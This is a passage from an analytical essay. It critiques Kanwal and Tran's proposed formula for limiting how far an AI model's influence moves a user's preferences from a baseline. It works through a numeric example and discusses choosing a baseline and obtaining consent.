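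Δ(t) = distance between the average θ_t under π and the average θ_t under π₀

The sum of Δ(t) over time must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

Suppose the baseline leaves her values at 6 and 5, and we measure distance by adding the changes in her two ratings. The leading question then produces a distance of 3 + 4 = 7. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far she is from the baseline at any moment. With δ = 7, the assistant could make the whole change at once, while with δ = 1 it could never make it, however slowly it went. A lasting change counts against the budget again at every step, so ten steps at a distance of 7 use up 70. A good change that lasts therefore uses more of the budget than a bad one that soon fades. Because the formula compares averages, a policy that might push her strongly either way could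 also appear to have no influence.

Other formulas could fix these problems. The baseline is harder to choose, and Kanwal and Tran leave it open, along with the distance measure and the limits. They acknowledge that how people would have developed without the system is a poor baseline when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A man who wants to stop gambling may need an assistant that moves him far from where he would otherwise end up. He could agree to a higher limit in advance, as long as someone other than the assistant asks him.
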